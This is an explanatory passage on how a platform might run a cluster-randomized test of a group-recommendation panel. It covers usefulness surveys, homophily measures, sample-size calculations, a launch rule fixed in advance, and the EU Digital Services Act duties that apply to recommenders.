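The two leaving rates describe different sets of people and groups, so the higher rate with the panel does not by itself show that the panel is harmful. Users with the panel kept six more groups per 100 people than users without it. They also abandoned 14 more, which took up some of their time and that of the groups' existing members. The platform therefore uses groups kept as the main engagement outcome and reports all three measures beside it.

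### Why engagement can't stand in for usefulness

The best evidence that what users engage with differs from what they say they value comes from an audit of Twitter's ranking, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users: the first ten that Twitter's algorithm would have shown, and the ten newest from accounts the person followed. They shuffled the tweets together and asked each user whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one.

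Twitter's own A/B tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. Yet users rated the tweets it chose only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the newest tweets, and rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower. Those political tweets were also much angrier.

Milli and colleagues then re-ranked the roughly 20 tweets by what users said they wanted to see. The new top ten were less angry and less partisan, mostly because they included fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Ranking this way could therefore increase homophily in what people see.

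But Milli and colleagues cite research on Facebook in which ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), feeds that young adults arranged themselves differed from the engagement-maximizing feed even more than random feeds did, yet contained a similar amount of content from the other political side. The effect may depend on the attribute and the available options, so the platform can't assume that a more useful panel will also increase mixing between groups.

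Milli and colleagues studied single tweets, not groups, and participants rated about 20 in one sitting, which may have tired them. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users. But a later study of X found a similar gap using a different method. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 US users about their basic values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to label the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their values (average rank correlation 0.30), while the values the algorithm amplified tended to conflict with them (−0.15).

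Likes and reposts matched people's values well in that study, but replies barely did. X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The evidence on replies is thin because only 149 participants supplied usable engagement data. But a comment in a group may be part of an argument the user would rather have avoided, so the platform should count comments separately from reactions.

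An intervention can improve one outcome while worsening another. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* tested five new ranking algorithms for six months around the 2024 US election. In the trial, 9,386 people installed a browser extension that re-ranked their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X. Across all five algorithms, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, but so did an index of the quality of people's social media experiences, by 0.038. People spent less time on Facebook and Reddit but more on X. The algorithm that added news articles caused the largest drops in both polarization (0.044) and the experience index (0.068).

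### Asking people what a group is worth

The survey has to use a question that both arms can answer. People without the panel can't rate its suggestions, so the main question is "In the past four weeks, how useful have groups on this platform been to you?" The five answers run from "not at all useful" to "extremely useful". Anyone who has used no groups counts as "not at all useful", because if the panel drew new users into groups, leaving out non-users would mean comparing different kinds of people in the two arms.

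In week 16, the survey also shows each person one group and asks whether they would want similar suggestions and whether they already knew of the group. For people in the control arm, the platform picks a group that the panel would have suggested. At IBM, taking familiarity into account changed which recommender looked best.

The platform also interviews a few dozen users from each arm, because a short rating question may miss preferences that people would express in conversation. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants described the feed they wanted either in an interview or through a structured form. Among those interviewed, 48% preferred the resulting feed and 29% preferred the baseline. Among those who used the form, the figures were 33% and 28%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

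The platform surveys 50 randomly chosen people in each cluster on fixed dates, because a survey triggered by joining a group would catch people at their most enthusiastic and miss everyone who didn't join. If a fifth of those invited reply, the platform gets 20,000 answers per survey.

Survey responses usually fall over time. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* received 16,823 responses to its first survey, 5,700 to its second and 3,739 to its third. Low response rates are less of a problem if they are equal across the arms and the same kinds of people reply, as seems to have happened in that trial. Suppose instead that 24% of people with the panel reply and 20% of people without it. Among those who reply, 60% with the panel and 55% without it call groups useful. The panel appears to add 5 points, but some or all of that difference could come from who replied.

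But one in six of the panel arm's respondents wouldn't have replied without the panel. The share of the other respondents who called groups useful would be 52% if all of these extra respondents did, and 72% if none did. So the effect on people who would have replied either way could be anything from −3 to +17 points. To narrow this range, the platform sends a one-question version to a random tenth of the people who didn't reply, and pays them for an answer.

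### Measuring who ends up with whom

For each user who makes at least one new contact during the test, the platform calculates the share of new contacts whose education differs from the user's. It averages this *cross-type share* within each cluster and compares the 1,000 cluster averages in one arm with the 1,000 in the other. It counts only new contacts because a large number of old ones would hide the panel's effect.

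The cross-type share of contacts can fall even when people make more contacts of both kinds. Suppose 100 users without the panel make 60 contacts of their own type and 30 of the other type, while 100 users with it make 90 and 36. The users with the panel make 20% more cross-type contacts, but their cross-type share is 29% instead of 33%. The platform therefore reports both counts along with the share.

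The second measure is the mix inside groups. For a group with n members, of whom n₁ have a degree and n₂ don't, the chance that two different members are of the same type is

same-type chance = [n₁(n₁ − 1) + n₂(n₂ − 1)] / [n(n − 1)]

A group of ten with nine non-graduates and one graduate scores 72/90, or 0.80. If people joined groups at random and both types were equally active, the score would average 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58. Rescaling the score like Coleman's index, so that chance mixing scores 0, gives the group (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) = 0.52. The formula doesn't pair members with themselves, because that would raise the average for random groups of five to 0.66 and make them look segregated.

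The platform can't give this score to individual users and compare the arms, because everyone in a group shares the same mix. Suppose a group has 50 members without degrees, half of them in each arm, and the panel brings in ten graduates. All 50 original members are now in a group that is 17% graduates, so comparing the 25 in one arm with the 25 in the other would show no effect. Counting the 60 members as 60 observations would also greatly overstate the precision. The platform instead assigns each group to the cluster that contained the most of its members at the start, calculates one score per group, and averages these scores within clusters. Groups with members in many clusters will still make the comparison less accurate, so the platform reports how many members came from outside their group's arm.

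### Small minorities

An average over all users can hide what happens to a small minority. Suppose the panel lowers by 10 percentage points the share of new contacts that minority-language speakers make outside their group. They are 2% of users, so the platform-wide average falls by only about 0.4 points, even counting the contacts that the majority loses as a result. The platform therefore analyzes minority-language speakers separately.

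The smallest change the test could detect depends on how the 20,000 speakers are distributed among clusters. Under the assumptions in the next part, it is about 1.1 points if they are spread evenly over all clusters and about 2.2 points if they are all in 100 clusters. Pairing clusters before randomizing prevents most of those 100 from being assigned to the same arm by chance.

A fall in outside contacts isn't necessarily harmful to a minority. Speakers of a small language may mainly want to find one another, and a group recommender could be the first tool that lets them. The platform therefore also compares minority users' usefulness ratings between the arms.

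### Attributes that are wrong or missing

Users state their education when they sign up, but some platforms would have to guess it. Suppose two types are of equal size and a classifier labels 90% of each correctly, with independent errors. Then

measured cross-type share = 0.18 + 0.64 × true cross-type share

A true share of 30% appears as 37%, and a true change of 1 point appears as 0.64 points. The platform can reverse the formula if it knows the error rate and the rate is the same in both arms. The rate won't be the same if the classifier uses group memberships as an input, because the panel changes them. The classifier would then be more likely to give two people who join the same group the same label, and the panel would seem to raise homophily even if it didn't. The platform must therefore label everyone from data collected before the test.

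Consent is harder because language can reveal ethnic origin, which is among the "special categories" of data that EU privacy law protects most strictly, along with political opinions and religion. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), from the board of EU privacy regulators, also warn about the accuracy of the inferences that recommenders make. It is safer to ask users about their language, rather than infer it, and to keep their answers away from the recommender.

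If 20% of people agree to answer, the platform knows both people's languages for only 4% of ties, because each tie needs two answers. In a group of 50, it would still know the language of about ten members, enough for a rough estimate of the group's mix, and combining many such groups gives a better one. But the estimate will be wrong if speakers of one language answer more often. If majority speakers are twice as likely to answer, an evenly split group will appear to be two-thirds majority speakers.

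### How many users the test needs

Randomizing clusters costs precision, and the *intra-cluster correlation* shows how much. It is the share of an outcome's total variance that lies between clusters. The *design effect* is the factor by which clustering shrinks the useful sample:

design effect = 1 + (users per cluster − 1) × intra-cluster correlation

With 500 users per cluster and a correlation of 0.02, this is 1 + 499 × 0.02 = 10.98. The million users are worth about 91,000 independent ones, or 45,500 in each arm. The smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, is

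smallest detectable change = 2.8 × standard deviation × √(2 / effective users per arm)

where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 for the significance level and 0.84 for the 80%. The standard deviation of users' cross-type shares is 0.25, about what chance alone would produce if people made three or four new contacts each and 30% of them crossed types. The result is 0.46 percentage points, compared with 0.14 if users were independent.

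| Design | Design effect | Effective sample | Smallest detectable change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent users | 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.14 points |
| 10,000 clusters of 100 | 2.98 | 336,000 | 0.24 points |
| 2,000 clusters of 500 | 10.98 | 91,000 | 0.46 points |
| 500 clusters of 2,000 | 40.98 | 24,000 | 0.90 points |

Smaller clusters look better in this table, but they would contain fewer of the ties that the panel creates.

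The number of clusters matters far more than the number of people in them. If only 40% of users made a new contact, the smallest detectable change would rise from 0.46 to 0.49 points. Even with unlimited users in each of the 2,000 clusters, it would be 0.44. This is why a survey can work with ten answers per cluster. At the same correlation, its design effect is 1.18, and it could detect a difference of 0.043 standard deviations, slightly larger than the fall in the experience index in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*.

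The correlation of 0.02 is an assumption that the platform can check before the test. At that value, the cluster averages would have a standard deviation of about 3.7 points. If the true correlation were 0.05, the smallest detectable change would rise from 0.46 to 0.71 points. If cluster sizes varied with a standard deviation of 250, it would rise from 0.46 to 0.51. If past behaviour explained half of the variation between clusters, adjusting for it would reduce the 0.46 to about 0.33.

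### Novelty, new users and the long run

Part of any early gain is usually a novelty effect, like the burst of interest in IBM's Fringe widget. Suppose the panel adds 50 joins per 1,000 users in its first week, made up of a lasting gain of 10 a week and a novelty effect of 40 that shrinks by a fifth each week. A two-week test would find an average of 46 extra joins a week. Weeks 9 to 12 would average 15, still above the lasting 10. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* cites industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a change in ranking, so the main engagement measure begins in week 9.

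Composition may behave differently. A group joined in week 2 can lead to friendships in week 15, so an early reading could miss most of the effect. The platform therefore measures new contacts over all 16 weeks and again after a year.

New users need a separate analysis because they arrive with no contacts or groups. If 3,000 people join each week, 48,000 will have joined by week 16, enough to detect a change of about 0.8 points in their cross-type share. New users invited by a friend go into that friend's cluster, and the rest go into a random one. New users also help identify novelty effects. If people who join in week 8 show the same early burst of activity as everyone did in week 1, the later decline comes from how long people have had the panel, not from the season.

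After the test, the platform uses two small groups of clusters to measure which effects last. The 200 clusters that never get the panel form a long-run *holdout*. Comparing them with the 1,600 clusters that have it lets the platform detect a difference of about 0.8 points. This comparison will probably understate the total effect, because people who have the panel can invite people in the holdout.

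The 200 clusters that lose the panel in week 17 show how much of its effect lasts. Some of the effect will last because people keep their groups and contacts. The platform's other algorithms may also have learned from what people did with the panel, as in the sleep-reminder campaign that Luo and colleagues studied. The platform therefore tracks which topics appear in the main feed after the panel is gone.

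The holdout leaves 100,000 people without a feature that may have proved useful in the test. Critics of LinkedIn objected that the company hadn't told members about its tests, so this platform explains the test to everyone in advance and lets people opt out of the survey and of the use of their personal details.

### A decision rule written in advance

Before week 1, the platform publishes its outcome definitions, attribute categories, chance baseline, analysis code and decision rule. It also tests the analysis on past data by assigning clusters to two imaginary arms 1,000 times. Nothing differed between these arms, so about 5% of the assignments should give a significant result. A much higher share would mean the method understates the uncertainty.

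The team doesn't look at the main results until week 16, except for a weekly check for serious harm that uses a much stricter significance threshold. Checking every week and stopping at the first significant result would raise the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 20%.

With 20 independent outcomes and no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 64%. Milli and colleagues tested 26 outcomes and controlled the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. All their significant results remained significant at a false discovery rate of 1%. The platform uses the same method for its secondary outcomes and names only one primary outcome of each kind: groups kept, the usefulness rating and the cross-type share by education.

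It launches the panel only if all of these hold:

1. The usefulness rating rises significantly.
2. The number of groups kept does not fall significantly.
3. The 95% confidence interval for the cross-type share excludes a fall of more than 1 point.
4. The same interval for minority-language speakers excludes a fall of more than 3 points, or their own usefulness ratings rise and a panel of such users approves the launch.

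The panel must pass every condition, so the platform doesn't need a stricter threshold for each one, as it would if any single success were enough. But the platform will reject some good panels. If a good panel had a 90% chance of passing each of four independent conditions, it would pass all four only 66% of the time.

The third condition uses a margin because a test can never show that an effect is exactly zero. Without the margin, a platform could pass by running a test too small to detect harm. The panel would pass this condition only 2.5% of the time if the true fall were 1 point, and about 85% of the time if it were half a point.

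| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| More groups kept, usefulness unchanged | Don't launch, and find out why people join groups they don't value |
| More useful, but the cross-type share may fall by more than 1 point | Don't launch, and test a ranking that gives less weight to shared contacts |
| More useful, composition within the margins, fewer hours on the site | Launch |
| Less useful, more mixed groups | Don't launch, and ask users what they disliked |

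The last row is a value judgment. Under this rule, the platform would reject an algorithm like the news one in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, which reduced polarization but worsened people's experience. A company that cared more about polarization could reasonably decide otherwise. Writing the rule in advance stops the company from choosing whichever outcome happened to improve, though it doesn't settle which outcome matters more.

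### What EU law requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, puts its strictest duties on "very large" platforms, which the European Commission designates because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the list in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Reddit's addition matters here because it is organized around communities that people join.

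The invented platform is far too small for these duties to apply. But unless it is run by a very small company, which the Act exempts, it must follow Article 27. The text published by the Council of the EU requires a platform to explain in plain language, in its terms and conditions, which criteria matter most to its suggestions and why. If it offers several versions of the recommender, it must also let users switch between them at any time.

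A very large platform would have to do much more:

- Assess systemic risks at least once a year, and before it deploys any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. The risks include harm to non-discrimination and civic discourse, and the assessment must consider how the recommender's design affects them (Article 34).
- Reduce the risks it finds. Article 35 lists "testing and adapting" recommender systems among the possible measures.
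- Pay for an independent audit every year (Article 37).
- Offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling (Article 38).
- Explain the design, logic and testing of its recommenders if regulators ask (Article 40).

None of this requires a platform to run a randomized test or measure homophily. But a plan like the one above would be strong evidence that a company had taken its risk assessment seriously, and the company would have to keep the supporting documents for three years. It's less clear whether a live test on millions of people counts as deploying the feature. If it does, the company would have to complete the assessment before running the test.

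The European Commission has begun to enforce these duties against recommenders. In November 2026, it preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the Act because of the "rabbit hole effect" of its "For You" feed, which recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, including videos about sadness or body image (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, reports that the Commission faulted both TikTok's risk assessment and its measures against the risk, and sees implications for other very large platforms with similar feeds. The case concerns harmful content, not who connects with whom, but a group recommender that learns from past joins creates a similar loop.

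The EDPB says a very large platform should stop collecting and processing personal data to profile a user while that user has the option without profiling switched on. A test would therefore have to keep these users in their assigned arms without giving them personalized suggestions. It should also compare how many people choose the option in each arm, since a panel that drives people to turn off personalization has probably failed them.

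Since October 29, 2025, outside researchers vetted by national regulators have also been able to request internal data from very large platforms to study systemic risks, as RPC's *Enhanced access to platform data under new rules* (2026) explains. They must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, tells applicants in *Vetted Researcher Data Access* to consider first whether public data would be enough.

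The European Commission found that X had broken the Digital Services Act (DSA) by delaying requests for public data, imposing tight quotas and blocking independent access. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* reports that platforms can't turn researchers away because of where they work or use contracts to ban scraping, the automated collection of data from public pages. Even so, *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025) found that significant legal, technical and organizational barriers remained.

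The new rules give researchers access to data but no power to run experiments. They could ask for the logs of a test that a platform has already run and recalculate its effect on group composition. But if the platform never withheld its suggestions from anyone, researchers couldn't tell how many people would have joined the same groups without them, which is also the problem with Facebook's 64% figure.
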